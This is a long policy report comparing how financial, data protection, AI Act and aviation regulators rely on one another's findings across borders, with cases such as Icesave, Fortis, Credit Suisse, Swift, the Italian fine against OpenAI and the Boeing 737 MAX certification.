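EU law requires colleges for banking groups with subsidiaries in several member states. Each year, the home authority, called the consolidating supervisor, combines the host authorities' assessments of their local subsidiaries into a report on the group's risks. The home and host authorities then try to agree how much capital the group and each subsidiary must hold above the legal minimum. They also decide jointly on the group's recovery plan, which describes how it would restore its finances in a crisis, and on requests to use internal models across the group.

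| Subject | Time to agree | If they do not agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra capital | Four months from the home authority's risk report | Home sets the group's requirement; each host sets its subsidiary's |
| Recovery plan | Four months from when the home authority sends the plan to the hosts | Home decides on the group's plan; hosts decide for their subsidiaries |
| Internal models | Six months from a complete application | Home decides for the whole group |

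Before the deadline, an authority can refer a disagreement on capital or models to the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that coordinates national bank supervisors. An authority can refer only some kinds of dispute about recovery plans. The EBA then has one month to decide, and the national authorities must follow its decision.

Suppose a French bank has a Polish subsidiary. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest euro-area banks, circulates its risk report on 1 March and proposes extra capital of 1.5% for the subsidiary. The Polish supervisor wants 3%. Either supervisor can refer the dispute to the European Banking Authority until 1 July. If neither does, the ECB sets the requirement for the group and the Polish supervisor imposes its 3% on the subsidiary.

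The fallback affects how hard each side bargains. On capital, the Polish supervisor loses little by waiting for the deadline, because it can then set the subsidiary's requirement itself. On models, waiting favours the home authority, so a host that objects has a stronger reason to compromise or refer the dispute to the EBA. The voting members of the EBA's main board are the heads of national supervisors, so the EBA is not entirely separate from the dispute.

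Supervisors from outside the EU can join these colleges if the EU members accept that their confidentiality rules are equivalent. They contribute to the risk assessment, but the joint decision does not bind them. Supervisors from countries that host only a branch can also attend, but they do not take part in the joint decision on capital.

### Crisis management groups

A college supervises a bank that is expected to survive. For the largest banks, authorities also have crisis management groups, which plan what to do if the bank is about to fail. These groups include institutions that a college may not, such as finance ministries and the resolution authorities that would restructure the bank or wind it up. The FSB made crisis management groups part of its international standards in 2011.

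The home authority decides when responsibility passes from the college to the crisis group, though the Basel Committee admits that the right moment "is not necessarily clear". Host authorities outside the group should get updates on its plans if a failure would seriously affect them, but the home authority decides how much to tell them, and its country's law may prevent it from telling them anything during the crisis.

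### Icesave and the limits of a warning

Three Icelandic banks failed in the same week of October 2008. Their combined assets were around ten times Iceland's economy, so the government could not have rescued them. One of them, Landsbanki, had collected savings over the internet under the name Icesave from roughly 300,000 people in Britain and more than 100,000 in the Netherlands. Because it did this through branches, European rules that also apply to Iceland made the Icelandic supervisor responsible for the bank's solvency, and the British and Dutch authorities could not require a local licence.

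Foreign officials had known for months that the banks were in danger. In April 2008 the Bank of England turned down a request from Iceland's central bank for emergency credit and offered instead to help find ways to shrink Iceland's banking system. British supervisors pressed Landsbanki to move Icesave into a British subsidiary, where they would have had more control, but the talks had not finished when the bank failed. Landsbanki opened Icesave in the Netherlands at the end of May. The president of the Dutch central bank later accused Icelandic officials of lying to him about the banks' condition.

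When Iceland's banks collapsed, each government protected its own citizens. Iceland moved domestic deposits into new banks and left the foreign Icesave deposits in the failed Landsbanki. Britain froze Landsbanki's British assets under an anti-terrorism law. The British and Dutch governments compensated their savers and spent years trying to recover the money from Iceland. But Landsbanki's remaining assets eventually covered the priority claims.

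Better communication might have prevented the Dutch launch. It would not have been enough in Britain, where supervisors understood much of the risk but lacked the power to force a change quickly. A commission appointed by Iceland's parliament later found that the head of the financial supervisor and the central bank's governors had been negligent. European rules had left savers in Britain and the Netherlands, both much larger countries than Iceland, dependent on those officials.

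### Fortis and the national balance sheet

Fortis was a banking and insurance group based in Belgium and the Netherlands, with a large business in Luxembourg. In 2007 it agreed to pay €24 billion for part of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, and by September 2008 it was running out of cash. Over one weekend the three governments agreed to invest €11.2 billion in its banks. Withdrawals continued, and the joint rescue broke down within days. The Dutch government bought the Dutch businesses for €16.8 billion. Belgium took over the rest of the main Belgian bank and arranged to sell most of it to BNP Paribas.

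Belgian and Dutch supervisors had worked together for years and had much of the same information. A Basel Committee working group that studied the case in 2010 found that they still assessed the situation differently and disagreed about how urgent it was. Their governments also had different interests. Dutch ministers did not want to put taxpayers' money into a group run from Brussels, and Belgian ministers did not want to give up the Dutch businesses for a low price.

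Fortis is stronger evidence against relying on colleges than BCCI, whose supervisors were reluctant to take responsibility. Fortis's supervisors cooperated, but the group still split along national lines once rescuing it required public money. The euro area later moved supervision of its largest banks to the ECB, so a group like Fortis would now have one supervisor for its Belgian and Dutch banks.

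### Credit Suisse and the unused plan

Customers withdrew enormous sums from Credit Suisse in autumn 2022. By March 2023, Switzerland's supervisor, FINMA, had spent months preparing for a failure with American and British authorities in the bank's crisis management group. Under their plan, FINMA would have written off the bank's shares and turned certain bonds into new shares, giving it fresh capital.

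The Swiss government chose a takeover by UBS instead, backed by large public guarantees and emergency loans. Ministers feared that carrying out the plan in nervous markets could set off an international crisis. FINMA also wrote off about 16 billion francs of bonds designed to absorb losses, while shareholders received about 3 billion francs. Investors in similar bonds elsewhere had expected shareholders to lose everything first. The next day, EU authorities said they would impose losses in that order, and the Bank of England gave a similar assurance.

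The FSB reviewed the episode later that year and concluded that cooperation within the core crisis group had been good, but recommended more communication with authorities outside it. The review fairly describes how well officials exchanged information, but the main decision was a political one made by Switzerland. The American and British authorities helped prepare a plan but had no power to make Switzerland use it. They may well have preferred the takeover, which avoided losses for the bank's ordinary creditors in Switzerland and abroad.

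### How well do colleges perform?

These cases are all failures, and a college that prevents a failure gets little attention. The EBA publishes some evidence on how colleges work in ordinary years. For *Supervisory convergence* (2026), EBA staff followed six EU colleges closely in 2025 and attended nine meetings. They assessed the level of cooperation, the quality of meetings and of documents such as risk assessments, and how well each college planned its joint decisions.

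Cooperation was good overall. Members warned each other early about problems such as falling capital or worsening loans, and most of the colleges let them question the bank directly. But information sharing sometimes depended mainly on the home supervisor, which in some colleges also did most of the challenging. Some members received documents only shortly before a meeting. Discussions tended to cover one subsidiary at a time, which left less room to consider risks to the whole group. Some colleges settled parts of their joint decisions mainly in writing, with little discussion of the proposed capital figures in meetings.

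The last finding is worrying because a host that receives a long assessment two days before the meeting can easily approve it but will struggle to find a mistake in it. The EBA chose these six colleges partly because it expected to find room for improvement, so they may be worse than average. But its measures cover how a college works, and a college could do well on all of them and still miss the problem that brings down the bank. The EBA also has a legal duty to promote colleges, which gives it some interest in reporting that they work.

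Colleges for anti-money-laundering supervisors have a similar record. Under EU rules, a financial company that operates in at least three member states has one, and the EBA belongs to all of them (EBA, *Report on the functioning of AML/CFT colleges in 2024-25*, 2025). The report found that the colleges had improved supervision by helping authorities exchange information, but had yet to achieve a central aim, dealing jointly with problems that affect several parts of a group. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA final report on AML/CFT colleges* (2025) adds that most supervisors had not adapted their colleges to the level of risk. A low-risk company could therefore take up as much of their time as a high-risk one.

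Another weakness is that each bank has a separate college. The Vienna Initiative, a forum of authorities and banks focused on emerging Europe, where foreign banks typically dominate the banking systems, is concerned about effects beyond the colleges, among other issues. If five parent banks each cut lending to the same country by 10%, each bank's college might judge its cut prudent, but the country would lose a tenth of the five banks' combined lending.

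### Swift, a supplier the world depends on

Supervisors have also used a college-like arrangement for a technology company. Swift, a cooperative based in Belgium and owned by its member institutions, carries the messages that banks use to instruct each other to make payments. *The 2025 financial and market infrastructures and payment services report* (Versluys, 2025) put its customers at about 12,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and territories. Swift does not hold the money, but a long outage would stop banks from sending many payments.

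The National Bank of Belgium leads the oversight because Swift has its head office there. The ECB and the central banks of the G10, which despite its name has eleven member countries, take part. The Financial Forum's *Swift cooperative oversight group operational risks high-level expectations (HLE)* describes four groups:

- The **Technical Group** examines Swift's systems.
- The **Oversight Group** of senior officials sets strategy and makes decisions.
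- The **Executive Group** takes conclusions and recommendations to Swift's board and management.
- The **Oversight Forum** informs and consults a wider set of central banks, chosen partly by their countries' share of Swift's traffic.

A dedicated team at the National Bank of Belgium follows Swift every day and passes information to the other central banks. The central banks judge the company against five expectations, on managing risk, information security, reliability, planning for new technology and communication with users. For most of the arrangement's history, they had no special legal power to enforce these expectations and relied on persuasion. They also did not approve Swift's products. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2005) stated that oversight did not certify Swift and that the company remained responsible for the security of its own systems.

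Persuasion was easier with Swift because its owners are also its users and want the service to be safe, so they largely agree with its overseers. A frontier AI developer with outside shareholders and fast-moving rivals might be harder to persuade.

The arrangement has also had a narrow remit. In 2006 newspapers revealed that Swift had been giving the US Treasury records of international payments for terrorism investigations. The National Bank of Belgium's *Oversight of SWIFT* (2006) responded that central banks were concerned with financial stability and the safe functioning of the infrastructure. The overseers had known about the transfers since 2002. Although the transfers raised a serious legal question, the overseers regarded them as outside their role, and secrecy rules kept them from alerting data protection authorities.

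Belgium has since given the overseers a firmer legal basis with a law passed in 2025. Under the law, a messaging provider becomes systemically important if it handles more than a set number of financial transactions in a calendar year, according to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' explanation of the bill. The law also gives the National Bank of Belgium stronger powers to demand information and enforce requirements on governance and cyber security. Versluys expected the bank to designate Swift in 2026, at which point the duties would apply in full.

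The other central banks had unusual influence over this law. The plan was for the Oversight Group to agree on the law's content before the proposal went to the Belgian parliament, so foreign authorities could help shape the home authority's powers without having powers of their own over Swift. Their influence does not extend to everything Swift does. EU sanctions required Swift to disconnect Iranian banks in 2012 and several Russian banks in 2022, and central banks outside the EU had no vote on either decision, even those in the Oversight Group.

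## Where does one authority's finding already bind others in finance, data protection and EU product law?

The central banks that oversee Swift can influence one another, but none has to act on another's conclusions. In four of the five arrangements below, however, one authority's decision binds the rest. The fifth, for foreign clearing houses, sets out when an authority should rely less on a company's home country.

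| Arrangement | Whose finding counts | Main time limit | If an authority disagrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countercyclical buffer for banks | The host's rate binds home authorities | Up to 12 months' notice of an increase | It must still apply the rate, up to 2.5% |
| EU banking passport | The home authority's licence binds hosts | Three months for the home authority, then two for the host | The host can take later disputes to the EBA |
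| Foreign clearing houses in the EU | The EU decides how far to rely on the home authority | Up to two years to adapt if the EU refuses recognition, plus a possible six months | The home authority has no veto |
| Data protection (GDPR) | The lead authority's decision binds the others | Four weeks to object to a draft | A board of all the authorities decides |
| AI Act safeguard procedure | One country's measure binds all the others | Three months to object | The European Commission decides |

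### Countercyclical buffers

Banks build up a countercyclical buffer, a layer of extra capital, when lending in a country grows dangerously fast, and can use it when the boom ends. The host authority, in the country where the borrowers are, sets the rate. Under the Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum*, its finding binds the home authority in every other member country, which must apply that rate, up to 2.5%, to its own banks' lending in the host country.

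Without this duty, a local bank would need more capital for a loan than a foreign competitor lending to the same customer. Borrowers would turn to the foreign bank, and the boom would continue.

Suppose a bank from Country A has 75% of its private-sector lending at home and 25% in Country B, weighted by the capital that the loans require. Country A sets a rate of 0.5% and Country B sets 2%. The bank's own rate is the weighted average:

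(75% × 0.5%) + (25% × 2%) = 0.875%

If the bank has $200 billion of risk-weighted assets, it needs $1.75 billion of extra capital, and $1 billion of that comes from Country B's decision. If Country B raised its rate to 4%, Country A would have to apply only a 2.5% rate, and the bank's overall rate would rise to 1%, or $2 billion. Country A could choose to apply the full 4%, which would bring the total to $2.75 billion.

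An increase in the buffer rate normally takes effect up to 12 months after the host announces it, but a cut applies immediately, including for foreign banks. In March 2020, as the pandemic began, the Bank of England cut the British buffer rate from 1% to zero, and foreign banks could also draw on the part of their buffers held against British lending. Their home authorities could still have stopped them from paying the money out to shareholders.

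A home authority that thinks the host is too cautious has no right to object and cannot appeal to an arbiter. It can require more capital than the host, but not less. The 2.5% ceiling limits what a host can impose on other countries' banks, and the host must explain its decisions and announce them at least once a year. The home authority's duty to match the host's requirement takes effect through each country's own rules, as do the surcharges on the largest banks.

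The record is still short. Members phased the buffer in between 2016 and the end of 2018, according to BIS's *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)*, and many had not set a positive rate before the pandemic.

### The banking passport

Since 1993, a bank licensed in one member state has been able to operate in all the others. To open a branch abroad, it notifies its home authority, which has three months to pass the file to the host authority. The home authority can refuse if it doubts the bank's finances or management. Once it receives the file, the host authority has two months to prepare and to list any local rules the branch must follow. After that, the branch can open even if the host authority has not replied. For services without a branch, such as online accounts, the home authority has one month to inform the host authority.

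The host therefore cannot contest the licence. If it later finds that the branch is breaking the rules, it must normally ask the home authority to act, and it can refer a dispute to the EBA. It can take temporary measures itself in an emergency. British and Dutch supervisors were in this position with Icesave, except that the EBA did not yet exist.

The Danske Bank case shows that dividing the work can also leave a gap. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion of payments from non-resident customers passed through the Danish bank's Estonian branch, much of it suspicious. The Danish and Estonian authorities each pointed to the other's responsibilities. EBA staff investigated both authorities and drafted a finding that they had broken EU law, but the EBA's board of national supervisors rejected it in April 2019.

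A bank can also change its home authority by moving its head office. Nordea, the largest Nordic bank, moved from Stockholm to Helsinki in October 2018. The European Central Bank replaced the Swedish authority as home supervisor and Sweden became a host country, although the move itself did not change Nordea's importance to Swedish borrowers.

Britain's departure from the EU shows how much the passport depends on shared law. In 2016 about 5,500 British financial firms held at least one passport into the rest of the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. About 8,000 firms from elsewhere in the EEA held at least one into Britain. These rights ended with the transition period on 31 December 2020. EEA regulators no longer had to accept British licences, even though Britain's rules were still almost identical to the EU's and the same officials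 enforced them.

### Foreign clearing houses

London's clearing houses could still serve EU customers, but on different terms. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade and pays if one defaults. Because it does this for thousands of trades at once, its failure could spread losses through the financial system.

A clearing house outside the EU needs two decisions before EU banks can use it freely. The European Commission must find that its home country's rules are equivalent to the EU's. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, must then recognise the clearing house itself. Since 2020, ESMA has also sorted these companies by their importance to the EU:

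- **Tier 1.** The clearing house is not systemically important to the EU, and ESMA relies mainly on the home authority.
- **Tier 2.** It is systemically important or likely to become so. It must meet the EU's own requirements under ESMA's supervision. It can ask for "comparable compliance", which means that ESMA accepts obedience to a home rule as obedience to the matching EU rule.
- **Substantial systemic importance.** If ESMA concludes that even this supervision would not be enough, it can recommend that the Commission refuse recognition for a particular service. EU firms would then have to clear that business elsewhere.

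ESMA considers the size and complexity of the clearing house's business, the effect its failure would have, its membership, the alternatives to it and its links to other institutions. Bank regulators use similar factors, but here a high score reduces deference to the home authority as well as increasing the clearing house's duties.

In 2020 ESMA put two London clearing houses, LCH Ltd and ICE Clear Europe, in Tier 2 and a third, LME Clear, in Tier 1. After examining the first two more closely, it found in December 2021 that three of their services were of substantial systemic importance: LCH's clearing of interest-rate swaps in euros and Polish zloty, and ICE's clearing of euro credit derivatives and of short-term interest-rate futures. One worry was that British authorities might make decisions about collateral that protected Britain at the EU's expense in a crisis.

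ESMA nevertheless recommended against refusal, because it judged that the costs to the EU of forcing the business to move would outweigh the benefits at that point. A host authority can therefore find that a foreign company is too important to leave to its home authority and still have no acceptable alternative.

The EU has since tried to build up clearing inside its own borders. It extended its equivalence decision for British clearing houses to June 2025 and then to June 2028, which gave firms time to prepare. Since June 2025, a new law has required many EU firms to keep an active account at a clearing house in the EU, and the larger ones must put some of their trades through it. In 2023, ICE closed its London credit-derivatives service, one of the three services that had worried ESMA.

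The EU also grants equivalence unilaterally and can withdraw it. In June 2019 the Commission let its equivalence decision for Swiss stock exchanges expire during a dispute over a wider political agreement with Switzerland, although nobody had found that Swiss supervision had worsened.

### The lead authority in data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives a company one main regulator for its cross-border use of personal data in the European Economic Area (EEA). This "lead authority" is the regulator in the country where the company has its main EEA establishment. For many large American technology companies, it is Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

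The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to raise a reasoned objection. An authority that stays silent counts as having agreed, and the decision binds it. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up mainly of the national authorities. The board normally has one or two months to decide by a two-thirds majority. If it fails, it has two more weeks to decide by a simple majority. The lead authority must follow the board's decision.

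These objections can change the outcome considerably. Ireland planned to fine WhatsApp €30–50 million for failing to explain its use of data, but imposed €225 million in 2021 after the EDPB told it to reconsider. Ireland also originally proposed no fine for Meta for sending data to the United States, but fined it €1.2 billion in 2023.

An authority that cannot wait can act alone for up to three months and ask the board for an urgent decision. Norway did this in 2023 when it banned some of Meta's targeted advertising. The board then required Ireland to extend the ban to the whole EEA.

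The board issued nine ordinary binding decisions between 2020 and 2023, and two urgent ones. Mondaq reports that it issued none in 2024 or 2025, although the caseload grew:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New cross-border cases | 350 | 414 |
| Procedures under the lead-authority system | 982 | 1,299 |
| Binding decisions by the board | 0 | 0 |

The EDPB (2026) counts 572 final decisions from the 2025 procedures. It regards the lack of disputes as a sign of growing consensus, which is plausible because the authorities have worked together for years. But those with few staff may also let a draft pass because they cannot examine it within four weeks.

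Most of the delay occurs before any draft decision exists. Ireland opened an inquiry into TikTok's transfers of data to China in September 2021 and decided the case in spring 2025, with no objections from other authorities. According to Mondaq's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*, the €530 million fine in that case was by far the largest of that year's penalties, and Ireland concluded 208 cross-border complaints as lead authority, up 43%. During an investigation, the other authorities can usually do little except wait, ask questions or claim urgency.

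A new EU law limits cross-border GDPR investigations to 15 months, which authorities can extend by 12, according to McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*. The law covers only cases that begin after 2 April 2027, as Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement* explains. With the full extension, an investigation could last 27 months, long enough for a frontier AI developer to release several new models.

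Appeals take even longer. WhatsApp challenged the board's decision against it, but the EU's Court of Justice did not confirm until 10 February 2026 that companies can challenge some of these decisions directly. DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026) describes the ruling as strengthening procedural safeguards for companies.

### Italy's fine against OpenAI

OpenAI had no establishment in the EEA when it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so it had no lead authority and every national authority could act for itself. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data, ten days after a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. It suspended the ban in April on conditions that included a public information campaign.

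OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the fault. The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024, and on 15 February the Irish authority recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's European establishment, which made Ireland the lead. The Garante sent Ireland the parts of its case about continuing conduct but kept those about breaches it considered finished. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month campaign across Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reports that this was the first GDPR fine over generative AI. The Garante's main finding was that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal basis.

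On 18 March 2026 a Rome court annulled the whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. The court held that the Garante had been entitled to open the case but should have transferred it once Ireland became the lead (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless another authority has already made a final decision. It also noted that other national authorities had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

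The Garante had argued that the transfer rule covered only continuing breaches. The court replied that a judge would then have to examine the alleged breaches just to decide which authority should examine them, and that one case could end up split between several regulators. It also found that none of the exceptions to the lead authority's control applied. These let a national authority handle a purely local case, take urgent temporary measures, or act if the lead authority declines the case.

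The court gave several reasons for rejecting the distinction between finished and continuing breaches, so *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the ruling, is unfair when it says the court dismissed the distinction without examining it. A better criticism is that the court never showed how Ireland could punish conduct that had ended before OpenAI had any establishment there. If Ireland cannot, a company could escape every authority by opening a European office before it is fined. The critique gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no EU establishment. If DeepSeek opened a recognised office a month before the first fine, all of those cases could fail.

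The EDPB's opinion offers some reassurance, since transferring a case would be pointless if the receiving authority could not decide it. But the opinion is guidance, not legislation, and the critique suggests the Court of Justice may need to settle the question. Ireland has announced no penalty for the conduct in the Italian case but, as PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* points out, OpenAI has no ruling that its practices were lawful either.

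The page for the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) now shows only a notice that the authority has "temporarily removed" the decision because of the judgment. No appeal appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

### Influence without a formal decision

Much of Ireland's work as lead authority never becomes a draft decision that other authorities can object to. Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission's 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026) describes a mostly voluntary process in which companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, give the Irish authority some access to AI products and answer its questions. The authority engaged with about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. It can recommend changes or ask for a pause, but it does not certify that a product complies. It made recommendations on 59% of the AI launches in 2024 and 2025, and 95% of launches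 went ahead without it delaying them.

This resembles the supervision that Wills proposes for frontier developers, and it can work quickly. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that after a few weeks of talks the companies, which it does not name, committed not to do so.

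People across the EEA benefit from that commitment, and no authority had to prove a breach. But if the Irish authority had accepted a weaker one, the other authorities would have had no draft decision to contest. The Irish authority says it works with them, which may be enough as long as they trust it. They can formally object only at the end of the process, after the lead authority has already made many of the important choices.

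### The AI Act's safeguard procedure

The EU AI Act instead borrows from product law, under which any member state can act against a dangerous product and the others must then follow or object.

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a national authority that suspects an AI system of endangering health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days. If the company doesn't, the authority can provisionally ban or restrict the system and must notify the Commission and the other member states. The measure is automatically deemed justified if nobody objects within three months, or within 30 days if the system uses a practice the Act prohibits. Every other national authority must then restrict the system in its own market without undue delay.

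If another authority or the Commission objects, the Commission consults the company and the country that imposed the measure. The Commission has six months from the notification to decide, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. Its decision either extends the measure to every member state or requires that country to withdraw it.

Suppose Spain bans software that monitors call-centre workers' emotions through their voices, a practice the EU AI Act prohibits except for medical or safety reasons. If Germany believes the software qualifies as a safety tool, it has 30 days to object. If it misses the deadline, it must act against the software too. The short deadline favours authorities with enough specialists to study a complicated system in a month.

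The procedure is new for AI, but older product laws show how it can work. In September 2023 France ordered Apple to stop selling the iPhone 12 after tests found that it exceeded an EU limit on radio energy absorbed by the body. Apple disputed the test method but changed the software for French users within weeks. The European Commission later backed the French finding, and Apple extended the change to the rest of the EU. Laboratories could measure the phone against a numerical limit that every member state had already accepted, but few of the dangers of a frontier model have such a limit.

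The safeguard procedure applies to AI systems, such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool, not directly to the general-purpose models behind them. The Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model across the EU. National authorities can ask the Commission to act and can send it evidence.

The distinction between systems and models matters because most people use a model through a product. The EU amended the Act in 2026, following a Commission proposal of November 2025. Under the proposal, the AI Office alone would supervise most systems built by the same company as the underlying model, as well as AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT would fall under the AI Office on both grounds. Spain would still supervise a recruitment tool that a Spanish start-up built on OpenAI's model, and a Spanish measure against the tool could spread across the EU while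 the model itself stayed on sale.

### Shared law, objections and an arbiter

Under the passport, the GDPR and the AI Act, all the participating authorities apply the same EU law, so a breach in one country is a breach in the others. An authority that disagrees can turn to an arbiter (the EBA, the EDPB or the Commission), whose decision the Court of Justice can overrule.

The right to object varies more. Data protection authorities can contest a draft decision before it becomes final, and AI authorities can contest a measure that already applies in one country. Under the passport, a host country can challenge only how a bank behaves after it arrives, which is late if the licence was a mistake. In clearing, Britain and the EU have no shared law or arbiter, and the EU kept the decision for itself.

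The countercyclical buffer is an exception because it binds authorities without a common statute, a right to object or an arbiter. Authorities can accept this because the host's finding produces only a single published rate with a ceiling, the home authority can always be stricter, and each country that applies its neighbours' rates can expect them to apply its own. It is the only one of the four binding arrangements that operates between the United States and the European Union.

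## What do aviation and medicines show about accepting another country's safety verdict?

The countercyclical buffer can bind American and European authorities partly because it is a single percentage with a ceiling. For decades, aviation and medicines authorities have accepted foreign findings that an aircraft design, a drug or a factory is safe, which are much harder to check than a percentage. In both fields, a single undetected error has spread to many countries at once.

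### Certificates for individual aircraft

Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, countries must recognise the airworthiness certificate that an aircraft receives from its country of registration. South Africa's *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence*, a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), quotes the article's condition that the requirements behind the certificate be "equal or above the minimum standards" that countries set under the treaty. For aircraft, these standards are in Annex 8, whose foreword, reproduced by GlobalSpec, describes them as the minimum basis for countries to let each other's aircraft fly into or over their territory. ICAO also audits whether countries can apply its standards.

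A Brazilian-registered jet can therefore land in Paris without French inspectors examining its design. But Article 33 does not cover moving the jet to the French register. If a French airline wants to buy the same jet and register it in France, the jet needs a European certificate, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) must first approve the design.

### Validating a foreign design

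The manufacturer's home authority examines a new design and issues a type certificate. Other authorities then "validate" the design by issuing their own certificates, based on the home authority's work and some checking of their own. Bilateral agreements determine how much they check.

The agreement between the United States and the EU took effect in May 2011. Its working rules are in FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* (2019). Under them, EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must give each other's certifications "the same validity" as their own. EASA's *FAQ n.44038* describes three levels of checking:

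- Acceptance, for minor design changes and many repairs. The second authority issues nothing of its own.
- Streamlined validation, for changes classed as basic. The second authority issues its own certificate without any technical work, within 15 working days for a design change or 20 for a type certificate.
- Technical validation, for everything else. The second authority examines the design, but follows a plan that concentrates on agreed "safety emphasis items".

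Each agency also audits a sample of the other's approvals, but it should not use the results to question an existing certificate unless it finds an unsafe condition.

The procedures encouraged both agencies to do less checking over time. The agencies had to record their working hours, test-flight hours and new technical queries on each major validation so that managers could track the reduction. None of these measures counted problems that a validation had missed. The measures were still in the version of the procedures amended on 2 April 2019, three weeks after Europe grounded the Boeing 737 MAX.

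### What Europe accepted in the 737 MAX

Boeing applied to the FAA and EASA in June 2012 for approval of the first 737 MAX model. The FAA certified it in March 2017, and EASA validated it the same month under an earlier revision of the procedures. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), its team concentrated on the main new features it had been told about, new compliance problems, and differences between European and American rules. The team looked closely at the new engines, the electronic spoiler controls on the wings, and the cockpit displays.

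EASA did not look closely at MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. EASA says nobody had "adequately highlighted" MCAS as new or critical. The software relied on a single sensor, so one bad reading could trigger it repeatedly. Boeing had classed an unintended activation as a "major" failure instead of a hazardous or catastrophic one, which allowed a less rigorous analysis. EASA's method was supposed to direct its experts to new and dangerous features, but it depended on Boeing and the FAA to identify them.

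On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for the fault, and EASA endorsed the order the same day. An FAA analysis that December, which a US House committee published a year later, estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. Airlines kept flying the aircraft while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people.

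### The groundings of March 2019

| Date | What authorities did |
| --- | --- |
| 11 March | China grounded its MAX fleet, and Indonesia followed about nine hours later. The FAA affirmed that the aircraft was airworthy. |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, India, Britain and the EU stopped flights. Canada's transport minister called a grounding premature. |
| 13 March | Canada grounded the aircraft, and the United States did so later the same day. Brazil and New Zealand also acted. |
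| 14 March | Japan and Russia followed. |

The FAA said on 11 March that it had no evidence to justify action, so it waited. EASA saw the lack of evidence as a reason to stop flights. It acted on 12 March because the two crashes looked similar, the aircraft was new, and it had no direct access to the investigation. By 18 March all 387 aircraft were out of service.

EASA's order also covered foreign airlines flying into, within or out of the EU. Recognition under Article 33 did not prevent countries from closing their airspace without American consent. They did so within days of the second crash, but not after the first, when EASA accepted the American remedy within hours.

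### What the joint review found

The FAA then invited a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, including China's and Indonesia's, to review how it had certified the flight controls. The team's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), criticized the FAA.

The FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. Most aviation authorities delegate some work, and the team did not consider delegation itself dangerous. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing may have had too few specialists, and the team heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who carried out approvals. Under the bilateral agreement, EASA recognised the FAA's use of such employees, so Europe was relying on the FAA to assess a system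 whose assessment the FAA had largely left to Boeing.

Boeing also changed MCAS during certification. It designed the system for sharp turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive, but did not update some of the certification documents. Around early 2016, the description of MCAS disappeared from the draft pilots' manual. The FAA board that judged what training pilots needed was not fully aware of the system.

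Some of the American assumptions also fit other countries poorly. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls. The team noted that this assumption made no allowance for differences in training. American airlines generally required pilots to have 1,500 hours of experience, while some countries required co-pilots to have only a commercial licence. More experienced crews might not have saved either aircraft, but a safety finding can depend on who will use the product, and the home authority may know little about users abroad.

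The team also observed that other authorities depend on the home authority to act in their interest after an accident, although the home authority applies its own view of acceptable risk.

### How Europe changed its practice

Fox Business' *Europe will not rely on FAA decision about 737 Max safety* lists EASA's four conditions for letting the aircraft return. EASA had to approve the design changes itself and carry out a broader review of the aircraft, investigators had to understand the crashes well enough, and crews had to have adequate training. EASA reports that about 20 of its experts worked on this for about 20 months, which is roughly 33 person-years on a single aircraft type if they all worked full-time.

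In its review, EASA identified a wiring fault that could have moved the stabiliser without a command from the crew, and Boeing had to separate the wires. The agency prohibited one kind of high-precision approach to airports because simulator tests had not fully supported it. It also persuaded Boeing to develop a more reliable way of measuring the aircraft's angle and later fit it to aircraft already in service. EASA cleared the MAX on 27 January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA.

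In AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021), EASA's director, Patrick Ky, says the agency's own staff tested the aircraft in the air and in simulators instead of relying on anyone else's results. The agency's report records a small exception for one type of failure, where EASA relied partly on tests by other authorities because the pandemic limited access to Boeing's simulator.

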